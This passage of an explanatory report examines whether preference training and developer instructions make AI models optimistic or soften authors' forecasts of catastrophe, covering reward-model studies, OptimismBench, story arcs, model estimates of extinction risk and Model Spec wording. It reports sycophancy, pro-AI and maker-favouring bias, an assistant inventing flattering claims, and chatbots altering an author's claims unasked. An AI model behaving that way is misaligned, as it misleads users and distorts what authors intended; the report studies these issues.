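Here, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier behaviour, so a small β allows large changes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this formula in detail, though their β is the inverse of the one used here. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training.)

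If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the hopeful ending by exp(0.2/0.1), which is about 7.4. Even odds become 7.4 to 1, so the model now writes the hopeful ending 88% of the time, although only 55% of raters preferred it. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Probability of the hopeful ending after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

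When β is 1, the model reproduces the raters' split exactly. Any smaller value exaggerates it.

The effect also depends on how open the choice was before training. If the rest of the report is so grim that a hopeful ending has only a 1% chance before training, the same training raises that chance only to 7%. This may help explain why grammar edits changed the student essays much less than rewrites did, since a model has fewer choices to make when correcting spelling than when writing a new paragraph.

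Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. If half of the model's answers ended hopefully and those always scored higher, even slightly, picking the best of four would produce a hopeful ending 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Real answers also differ in clarity and accuracy, so a small bonus for hope wouldn't always decide which one is kept.

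Shapira and colleagues show that strong training can favour a type of answer because a few examples of it score extremely well, so hopeful answers don't need to score higher on average to become more common. Suppose every bleak ending earns a reward of 0.1. Most hopeful endings earn 0, but one in ten is unusually stirring and earns 0.5, which makes their average 0.05. With β at 1, training would lower the share of hopeful endings from 50% to 49%. Stronger training, with β at 0.1, would raise it to 85%, and nearly all of those endings would be the stirring kind.

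This arithmetic doesn't show that raters favour hope. If 55% of them preferred the bleak ending, the same training would make the model write it 88% of the time. Shapira and colleagues say that optimisation can amplify a bias but doesn't create one. Their experiments concern sycophancy. They found that reward models often scored agreement with a user's false belief above a correction, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

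Hiring more raters would not correct a bias they all share, because shared biases do not average out, as *BA-DPO* (2026) points out. The paper proposes a training method that estimates a shared bias and removes it, but the developer has to specify which feature of the answers the bias concerns. A developer who never suspected that raters favour hopeful endings would not know to correct for it.

### What reward models favour

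Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such leanings in ten publicly available reward models. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 entries for some models. Positive words generally scored higher than negative ones. One developer's reward model based on Google's Gemma ranked "love", "hope" and "joy" near the top, and the same developer's Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first.

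Positive words are good answers to that question, so the researchers also asked for the worst thing ever, and negative words scored higher. The reward models therefore seem to favour words that fit the question. If they favoured cheerful language in general, "love" and "hope" would have scored well on both questions. This suggests that a bleak answer can earn a high reward when someone asks about a bleak subject.

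On the first question, eight of the ten reward models separated positive words from one another more sharply than negative words. On the question about the worst thing, only five of the ten separated negative words more sharply. Christian and colleagues suggest that developers may cause this imbalance by asking raters which answer is better and never which is worse. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a reward model on ratings of which answer is worse. Their main results also concern single words, not forecasts with probabilities or dates that could be wrong.

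Preference training may favour vague answers more than hopeful ones. Some words, including "depends", scored well on both of the opposite questions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language models acting as judges favoured vague answers more than people did. Training on such rewards would encourage hedging. A model might replace "a 30% chance" with "could" even if nothing in the training favours good news.

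Some evidence also suggests that reward models favour encouragement. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) broke a reward model's scores down into components and found one that raises the reward when text offers guidance and support. Text that activates it includes an offer of more help and a message that ends "Take care!" But a reply can be kind to the user without being optimistic about the world, for example by offering help while predicting a disaster.

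A reward model can also acquire a leaning that its developer tried to avoid. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used language models instead of human raters to judge answers by written principles that discourage sycophancy. The reward model based on Gemma's judgments still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was near zero with Qwen's judgments and negative with those of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The choice of judge could presumably also determine whether a reward model favors optimism.

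Language models acquire some leanings before preference training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on the same preference data but started from different language models. Those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The base models differed in the same way before any preference training. Some of a model's optimism may therefore come from its pretraining text.

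None of these studies ran the most relevant test, which is to compare how reward models score two equally accurate and well-written answers to a question about the future, one hopeful and one bleak. The evidence shows that reward models have leanings their developers did not intend, but not that optimism about the future is one of them.

### Sixty pairs of predictions

If preference training makes models optimistic, the probabilities they give should reveal it. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios with uncertain outcomes. In one, a student has attended most classes before an exam but is unsure of some topics. In another, someone has kept up a new exercise routine for two weeks. The researchers asked each model for the probability of a good outcome, such as passing the exam, and separately for the probability of the corresponding bad outcome. They then calculated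 a score called Skew:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

A person either passes an exam or fails it, so the two answers should add up to 100, which gives a Skew of zero. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative Skew pessimistic.

By that definition, 14 of the 16 models they tested were optimistic. Their scores ranged from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at +10.0. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

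To find out the effect of the training that turns a base model into an assistant, Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with their chat versions. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and learned from the same original text, so this later training should account for most of the difference between them.

| Model | Base Skew | Chat Skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
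| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Preference training raised the score of every Llama model and lowered the score of every Qwen model, so it doesn't always make models more optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Meta rewarded helpfulness when it trained Llama, while Alibaba put more weight on truthfulness when it trained Qwen.

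The comparison has two weaknesses. Base models are bad at following instructions. The two larger Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time and the Mistral base model only 11%, so the Mistral result means very little. Developers also usually train a model to imitate example answers before preference training, so the changes in the table combine the effects of every step of the later training.

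### Why a positive score is not optimism

A more basic problem is that Skew doesn't measure optimism. A model that gives a startup an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure may be far too hopeful, but its Skew is zero because the two answers add up to 100%. A model that gives 60% for both outcomes scores +20, even though it rates failure as likely as success.

The score can even count a forecast as pessimistic when most people would call it hopeful. Cho and Koshiyama introduce their method with an example in which a model rates a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. The Skew is 70 + 15 − 100 = −15, which counts as pessimistic. They also print a real example, in which GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing the exam and a 20% chance of failing. They call these answers pessimistic too, because the Skew is −8.

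Skew mainly measures whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low in general. A model that tends to answer yes to any question will give high probabilities for both outcomes, so its skew will be positive.

Cho and Koshiyama also report the good-side and bad-side averages for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The table converts these to percentages. Its last column gives the estimated chance of a good outcome, which is the average of P(success) and 100 − P(failure).

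| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The Skews differ by more than 20 points, but the combined estimates are all between 46% and 51%. The combined estimate from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the supposedly pessimistic model, is slightly more hopeful than those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which the paper labels optimistic. Sonnet stands out because it gave lower figures for both outcomes.

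The paper defines classical optimism as an average above 50 for good outcomes and below 50 for bad ones. None of the six models fits that definition. Haiku and Gemini Pro fit the paper's definition of pessimism, with averages below 50 for good outcomes and above 50 for bad ones. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from "joint inflation" rather than optimism, but still count it among the 14 optimistic models.

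This doesn't prove that the models are realistic, because the scenarios have no known answers and the researchers did not ask people the same questions. If only a third of such students, startups and exercise routines succeeded in real life, all six models would be too hopeful.

The comparison between base and chat models has the same problem. The two answers from the Llama-3.2-1B base model added up to only about 66 on average, while the chat version's added up to about 107. Training may have made the model more optimistic or just raised all its figures. For Qwen3-14B, the total fell from about 116 to almost exactly 100, so its answers became more consistent, but not necessarily less optimistic.

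A writing assistant with a positive Skew might not soften bleak forecasts. It could instead overstate the likelihood of whatever it describes, whether that is a deadly pandemic or a universal flu vaccine.

### When the question changes

Cho and Koshiyama also asked seven models two other kinds of question about ten of the scenarios and scored the answers with the same formula. When they asked how strongly a model would recommend acting and how strongly it would recommend not acting, six of the seven scored negative, with Llama 3.3 70B lowest at −69.6. When they asked how significant the opportunities and risks were, all seven scored positive, from +16 to +42.

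The paper interprets these results as caution about recommendations and optimism about opportunities. But a score of −69.6 means Llama's two recommendations added up to only about 30 out of a possible 200, so it tended to advise against both acting and not acting. Similarly, a model that rates both the opportunities and the risks as very important gets a high positive score, whatever it expects to happen. The results do show that the sign of a model's score can change with the kind of question, so one score can't describe its overall outlook.

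Other results from the study suggest that the text a model is given matters more than any built-in tilt. Adding one encouraging sentence to a scenario raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13 to 15 points, and adding one discouraging sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. An author's draft usually contains many such sentences. In 15 separate scenarios that stated the probability, every model repeated the correct figure. An author who writes "30%" therefore leaves less room for a tilt than one who writes "a serious risk", provided the assistant keeps the number.

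The 60 main scenarios cover study, work, business, home life, health habits and public policy. Examples include a thesis defence, an attempt to drink less soda and a plan for rural broadband. None involves a catastrophe. The researchers chose situations where a reasonable estimate would fall between 20% and 80%, whereas a catastrophe often has a much smaller probability and few precedents. The results may therefore not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe, and a model that is realistic about exams might still be too hopeful or too gloomy about human extinction.

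### How models end stories

Fiction is another place to look for optimism, because a model can write a story without being told how it should end. Fiction also resembles a common way of presenting long-term risks, the scenario, which is a short narrative of how events might unfold. A scenario's ending works as a forecast, even if the writer intended it as only one possibility.

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), in which Tian, Huang and colleagues collected plot summaries of 819 little-known recent films. They gave GPT-4 each film's genre, along with a disguised version of its title and opening situation, and had the model write its own summary. Trained readers then sorted 440 of the human and GPT-4 summaries by story arc, meaning how the main character's fortunes rise and fall.

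| Story arc | Human stories | GPT-4's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The two falling arcs made up about 24% of the human stories but only 3% of GPT-4's. In more than half of GPT-4's stories, someone gets into trouble and then gets out of it. That was also the most common arc in the human stories, so GPT-4 exaggerated a preference people already have. The human and GPT-4 stories differed most in mood in their second halves.

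A writer who asked such a model for a hundred scenarios of the next century might therefore get many disasters, but hardly any in which things stay bad. A reader could conclude that recovery is almost certain. Film plots are a poor guide to how often real societies recover, and human screenwriters have commercial reasons to prefer happy endings.

Tian and colleagues mention preference training as one possible explanation, but they had no base version of GPT-4 for comparison. Later work gives some support to the idea that preference training affects the content of models' stories. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno that traced the recurring names, settings and professions in AI stories to preference data rather than to the text models first learn from. That study was about repetition, though, and stories can repeat these elements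 whether they are happy or bleak.

More recent studies have also found that model-written stories avoid serious trouble. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In most of them, the main character lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving local traditions, often through a festival. The stories left out or toned down real conflicts. The prompt specified only the country and a length of about 1,500 words, so both the mild problem and the happy ending came from the model. A scenario writer has usually chosen the problem already, which leaves less up to the model.

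Science fiction is closer to writing about the future. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped the relationships between characters in science-fiction stories written by people and by models. The models' characters got on better with one another, and hostile relationships formed denser networks in the human stories. If a scenario of a future war or an arms race had the same bias, its governments might cooperate more readily than the author expects. That would change the forecast, because the rest of it often depends on whether governments cooperate.

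The most detailed evidence on training is less favourable to the idea that it makes models cheerful. Li and colleagues studied OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes versions from each stage of training. They cut off human short stories partway through and had four versions of the 32-billion-parameter model continue them. Software then labelled the main emotion in each sentence. For 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, the results were as follows:

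| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors, and the fully trained model wrote far less. The stories became calmer, which is closer to flattening than to optimism, because sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the first stage of training. If training had simply made the model more hopeful, sadness should have fallen and warmth should have risen.

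Preference training was only part of the reason the model's stories were flatter than human ones. Li and colleagues measured how unevenly a story moves from one subject to another. Human authors tend to linger on one subject and then jump to the next. The base model's stories were 8% less uneven than the human ones. The gap grew to 15% after the model learned to imitate example answers and to 22% after preference training, then stayed there through a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. The stages before preference training had therefore produced more than half of the gap.

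Chat versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma also wrote calmer continuations than their base versions, but they stayed closer to the human authors than OLMo did. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up about 41% of the human continuations, 33 to 39% of those by the three chat models and about 20% of those by the fully trained OLMo. The strength of the effect therefore seems to depend on how the developer trains the model.

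Li and colleagues did not record how the stories ended or ask readers what they thought of them. A flattened disaster scenario could still end in disaster but lose the sense that events can suddenly get out of control. A reader might then imagine years of gradual decline when the author expects a crisis to develop within days.

*StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories in which the human-written one was better, and found that they tended to score the AI-written one higher. If AI-written stories have milder conflicts and happier endings, training on such rewards could push the next model in the same direction, even if no human rater had asked for it.

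It isn't clear how far all this applies to the newest models, because none of the later studies repeated the count of story arcs to check whether unhappy endings are still as rare as they were in GPT-4's output. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling assistant developed with writers, notes earlier complaints about "overly moralistic and predictable endings" but says that models' creative writing is improving. It cites an experiment in which models given extra training on particular authors' work imitated their style well enough to satisfy expert judges in blind tests. Training can evidently change how a model writes fiction, but a model that imitates a style well may still write predictable endings.

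Two scenarios can describe the same events and still differ in outlook. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) give an example from climate news, contrasting the narrative "act now to avert disaster" with "already too late to make a difference". Either could follow the same account of melting ice, so if an author writes only that account and has a model continue it, the model's text determines the outlook.

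Writers can make that choice themselves. When Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 consider story arcs before writing, its plots were about 45% more varied than with an ordinary prompt. The model could write other kinds of story but rarely did unprompted. Someone who wants a scenario to end in collapse should therefore say so in the outline and check that the last paragraph doesn't add a recovery.

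## What models say about the risk of human extinction

None of the scenarios that Cho and Koshiyama used to measure optimism involved a catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models about the largest one. Each had to give the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". (Disempowerment means roughly that people survive but lose control of their future.)

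Grace and colleagues (2024) had asked AI researchers the same question in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, so Kauk could compare the models' answers with those of 1,321 researchers.

### A narrow range around 10%

Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers, which controls how long it works on a problem before answering, and averaged the five answers. These are the results at the models' default settings:

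| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The typical model's estimate of the risk was twice the typical researcher's. But the researchers' mean was higher than the models', because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. Which group looks more worried therefore depends on the choice of average. The researchers also disagreed with each other far more than the models did, which is a clearer difference between the groups.

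Averaging each model's answers makes the models look a little more alike than they are when compared with the researchers, who each answered only once. According to Kauk's reliability figures, almost half of the variation in single answers came from the same model answering the same question differently. That implies a standard deviation of about 6 points for single answers, which is still only a quarter of the researchers'.

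The models also learned from much of the same text, so their answers are far from being 241 independent opinions. They mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or the like in 18% of the explanations. Kauk thinks the 10% plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. That writing presumably includes the 2023 survey and remarks like those of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who put the risk at 10 to 20%. Hinton also said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

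More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. In Kauk's statistical analysis, the estimate rises from 7.0% for a model that costs $0.03 per million tokens (word pieces) of input to 13.2% for one that costs $16. Newer models did not give higher figures than older ones, but they agreed more closely. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened the ranges that models gave around them, mostly upward. The top of the range was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium one.

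The models agreed even more about the cause. Kauk had them pick the most likely cause from four options, and they chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, a competitive race to deploy AI in 10%, and accidents at careless organisations in 1%. They almost never chose deliberate misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus.

All these results come from one prompt in English, and answers on this subject depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked another group of researchers about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the difference must come from the wording or from chance differences between the groups. That difference is as large as the gap between the models' median and the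 researchers'.

Models may be just as sensitive to wording. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, a small demonstration on an AI company's website, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 all settled on 26 to 50% when asked a different question about AI catastrophe.

### If the 10% leaked into edits

Nobody has shown that a model's own estimate of this risk affects how it edits other people's estimates. If it did, the likely result would be flattening, because authors differ so much and models so little. Suppose an assistant keeps 80% of an author's figure and takes the other 20% from its own:

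edited figure = 0.8 × author's figure + 0.2 × 10%

| Author's figure | Edited figure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 99% | 81% |

The 80% figure is invented, but well-known people hold views at both ends of the table. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists public estimates of 0% from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, about 50% from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development. This assistant would make LeCun sound slightly worried and Yudkowsky slightly hopeful.

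At least half of the researchers in the 2023 survey answered 5% or less, so the assistant would make at least half of their forecasts bleaker. Yet their mean forecast would fall from 16.2% to 15.0%, because the very high figures would drop by more than the low ones rose. Someone who looked only at the mean would conclude that the assistant softens forecasts.

People who write warnings are probably more worried than most researchers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. They adapted the 2023 question by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer was 40–60% before the talk and 60–80% after it.

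People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public, but they may well resemble the people who write about the danger. If so, an assistant that pulls every forecast toward 10% would soften most of the warnings it edits, even though it has no bias toward good news.

### Why answering differs from editing

Kauk's prompt required the model to give a number but included no estimate to copy. When a model edits a draft that already says "50%", the easiest choice is to leave that number unchanged.

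A model's estimate can also change with the text it is given. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, Kimi K2.5 lowered its estimate of the chance of human extinction from 25% to 10% after other models presented their arguments. Its explanation mentioned expert surveys and the other models' point that extinction is a high bar because people are spread around the world. This is one exchange on a company's website, but a draft that argues at length for 50% might similarly pull the model's estimate toward the author's. The model's edits would then follow the author's view instead of softening the forecast.

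In the experiments of Tsirtsis and colleagues, too, a model's stated opinion was only a weak guide to its edits.

A model can add its own view to a forecast without changing the author's number. For *ChatGPT downplays AI's threat to humanity*, a Windows Central reporter asked Microsoft's Copilot what would be the main cause of the end of civilization by 2150. Copilot listed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, then added that "human extinction is unlikely". That phrase fits an estimate of 10%, though people tend to take "unlikely" to mean nearer 18%. If an assistant added it to a draft with no figure, it would soften the forecast of an author who meant 50% and make the forecast of one who meant 1% much bleaker.

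The agreement about causes could matter too. An author who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus might ask an assistant to expand a short draft and get back several paragraphs about machines that escape human control. The probability might not change, but readers would worry about a different problem and perhaps favour different laws. No one has tested whether models do this.

### How a model can favour AI and still call it dangerous

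Models that favour AI in their advice might also play down its risks. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models 100 requests for the five best options in investment, study, careers and start-ups. None of the requests mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. There is no correct share to compare this with, and every request asked for the best or most promising current options, which may invite fashionable answers.

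In the researchers' second experiment, the models estimated salaries for 2,004 American jobs whose actual pay was known. Half the jobs were in AI, and the researchers had matched them with the others on occupation, state, industry and pay level. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The researchers then swapped the titles within 495 pairs of matched jobs and changed nothing else. An AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

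In the third experiment, models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications various American college programmes had awarded. Compared with the true numbers, the estimates for AI programmes were about 28% higher than those for similar computing programmes. All 11 models' estimates favoured AI in both the salary and degree experiments.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes but did not test them, including training text that associates AI with growth and instructions that tell a model it is an AI assistant.

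None of this conflicts with a 10% risk of extinction. One would expect a very powerful technology to bring both high pay and high danger, and many people believe in both. In the 2023 survey, 64% of researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes from advanced AI. Nearly half of those who expected good outcomes on balance still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones, such as extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of about 10 to 25% in interviews while their companies keep building AI. A model trained on career advice and on those interviews could reproduce the enthusiasm in one answer and the fear in another.

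A pro-AI bias might affect a forecast's date more than its probability. If a model overrates how fast AI is growing, it might shift an author's timeline earlier, which would make a promise of prosperity more optimistic and a warning more urgent. The salary and degree estimates are only indirect evidence of this.

Some models also favour the company that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more positively than those of other companies. If they show the same bias when editing, a company's assistant could weaken a draft that accuses the company of neglecting safety, even if it leaves the estimate of the risk unchanged.

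### No direct test on writing about catastrophe

No published experiment appears to have tested whether writing assistants change the forecasts in drafts about AI takeover, pandemics, nuclear war or climate tipping points. The experiments on climate posts cover a similar subject, but the researchers scored sentiment or stance, not forecasts.

Belem and colleagues' work on the certainty of scientific claims is closer in method. In the news-style rewrites they read, which were only some of the total, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 tended to drop hedges and use stronger verbs, such as "discovered". If a paper suggested that an ice sheet may be close to collapse, a rewrite like that could present the collapse as an established fact, which would be bleaker than the scientists intended. Human journalists do this too. Belem and colleagues cite estimates that the media overstate around 30% of the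 scientific findings they report.

*Arguing all sides with ChatGPT 4.5*, a forum post, describes one informal test in which ChatGPT was asked for essays on different sides of the debate about AI risk. One essay was to conclude that there is "no danger at all from AI". ChatGPT had resisted arguing that position before, but this time it wrote the essay. This suggests that a model will draft in either direction on request, but it is little evidence of how a model edits when the author has already made an argument and hasn't asked for a new one.

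Another forum post, *Spooky thought tonight, A cognitive issue the presents as a shared hazard*, describes how its author's view shifted while Claude and ChatGPT were helping to reframe an earlier post. The author couldn't tell whether further thought or the assistants had caused the change. If an assistant changes what authors believe as they write, comparing the finished text with their final opinions would miss the effect. That is a good reason to record their forecasts before they start.

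The most detailed complaint comes from *Are LLMs Making You Sound Less Certain Than You Are?*, in which a writer describes her own experiments with chatbots. She reports that ChatGPT kept adding phrases like "Honestly, that surprised me" to her findings. Most of these edits changed only the tone, but when she wrote that the habit might reflect a bias against women, ChatGPT repeatedly turned this into a vaguer point about people in general. She admits her suspicion may have been wrong, but it was the claim she wanted to make. An author with an unusual theory of how a catastrophe might happen could have the same trouble.

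Claude Opus 5.5 helped with the analysis and prose of Kauk's paper, so the paper is an example of the kind of writing that nobody has tested. Kauk checked the output, and there is no sign that the model changed any conclusion, but readers have no earlier draft to compare. Kauk's 3,330 queries cost about $35 in total, so having models edit a few hundred forecasts would be cheap. Most of the cost of a direct test would come from paying people to read the results.

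## Instructions from developers that set a model's outlook

Developers also write instructions about how hopeful or cautious a model should be. They can use these instructions in training, for instance by rewarding answers that fit a list of principles. They can also put them in a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before each conversation and that users usually don't see.

Researchers can learn more about the effects of system prompts than about the effects of principles used in training. If they have a prompt's text, they can delete one line and compare the model's answers with and without it. To test a training principle, they would have to retrain the model without it, which hardly anyone outside the company that developed the model could do.

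### An email about an interview

In the summer of 2025, a relative of the journalist Vauhini Vara heard about an interview Vara had given on AI and sent an email praising how Vara had "thoughtfully balanced the benefits of AI", such as enhancing creativity and helping people communicate across languages. Vara's views were actually critical, according to *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism*, Briefly's summary of the article Vara wrote under the same title for *The Atlantic* that December. Vara concluded from the email's flattery and many em dashes that the relative had used AI.

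Besides sounding cheerful, the email credited Vara with a position she didn't hold, and someone who hadn't heard the interview might have believed it.

Vara also discusses the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how it wants its models to behave. In September 2025, OpenAI added a sentence about drawing inspiration from humanity's history of innovation, and from how "progress and technology have consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth". The assistant should also try to help continue "that momentum". Vara thinks this conflicts with another part of the Spec, where OpenAI has always told its models to "assume an objective point of view".

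The email doesn't show that the new sentence caused the error. The relative sent it in the summer, before OpenAI announced the update on 12 September. OpenAI may already have been training its models along similar lines, but a simpler explanation is that the relative asked only for a friendly note about an interview on AI. The model then had to invent the compliments, and praise for a balanced view of AI's benefits is easy to invent. Nobody can tell how much information the model had about the interview without seeing the relative's request.

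### How OpenAI reworded its call for optimism

The sentence belongs to a passage headed "Be rationally optimistic". An earlier version of the passage was already in the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in April:

| | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | "generally hopeful and positive" | the same |
| Reason for hope | Hope has value, and things can work out for the better | Innovation has consistently brought progress |
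| Limits | No false hope, and no playing down of unpleasant information | No sugar-coating, and no "overly" softened responses |

In both versions, OpenAI adds that optimism doesn't require a cheerful spin.

The April limits fit forecasts better than the October wording does. An assistant that changed a 30% chance of disaster to 15% would clearly be playing down unpleasant information. The October wording also discourages this, but it bans only excessive softening, so it could allow a little.

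The new reason for hope is also a debatable claim about the world, since technology has done harm as well as good. An author who warns about engineered viruses may be arguing that past progress is a poor guide to the future.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention only "expanded principles and examples" for the default personality and give no reason for the sentence. The examples suggest that OpenAI was thinking about encouragement rather than prediction. In them, a user complains of being bad at drawing faces. The good reply admits that faces are difficult and suggests exercises, while the bad one says "I bet you're better than you think" and is marked down as overly optimistic.

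Users can override the passage, but under the October 2025 rules they must do so explicitly. OpenAI contrasts such defaults with weaker "guidelines", which a model can set aside based on context. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A gloomy draft presumably counts only as context, so an author who wants to keep the gloom would need to say so.

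### Rules about other people's writing

In April 2025, OpenAI also had a rule that an assistant asked to "transform" a text, such as by translating or reformatting it, should alter only what the user asked it to. In one example, a user wants labels added to code that contains a bug. The assistant should add the labels, leave the bug in place and point it out separately.

Under this rule, an assistant editing a forecast would keep the author's 30% and perhaps add a note that the figure looks high. The rule clearly applies when the assistant is only correcting grammar, but less clearly when it is polishing, because someone who asks for a better text has invited changes without specifying which ones.

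On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it introduces in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them are faithfulness to human intent, and honesty and transparency. The second includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This guidance could help an author whose draft is plainly meant to alarm.

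OpenAI also retired most of the detailed style guidance. The call for optimism seems to have been part of that guidance, so the sentence about innovation may have been removed too. But a model trained under the earlier Spec could keep the habit of optimism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic published a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models, in January 2026, asking Claude to be diplomatic without being dishonest. Claude may choose what to emphasise and may deliver bad news with compassion, but it should not mislead people and should generally avoid being deliberately vague. Replacing "30%" with "could" to spare readers' feelings would seem to break that rule.

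Anthropic also gives the example that someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want substantive changes to its content. This applies to polishing more directly than OpenAI's rule about transforming text. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts, so Claude can write a persuasive essay for someone whose conclusion it would not endorse. The constitution itself has hopeful passages, including one about AI compressing decades of scientific progress into years.

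These documents describe what the companies want, but models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 such instructions, using other models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20% between providers. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke the rule about rational optimism by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement. Both models are old now, but the example shows that a model can be too optimistic even when its developer has warned against it.

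### How one line tilted Grok's explanations

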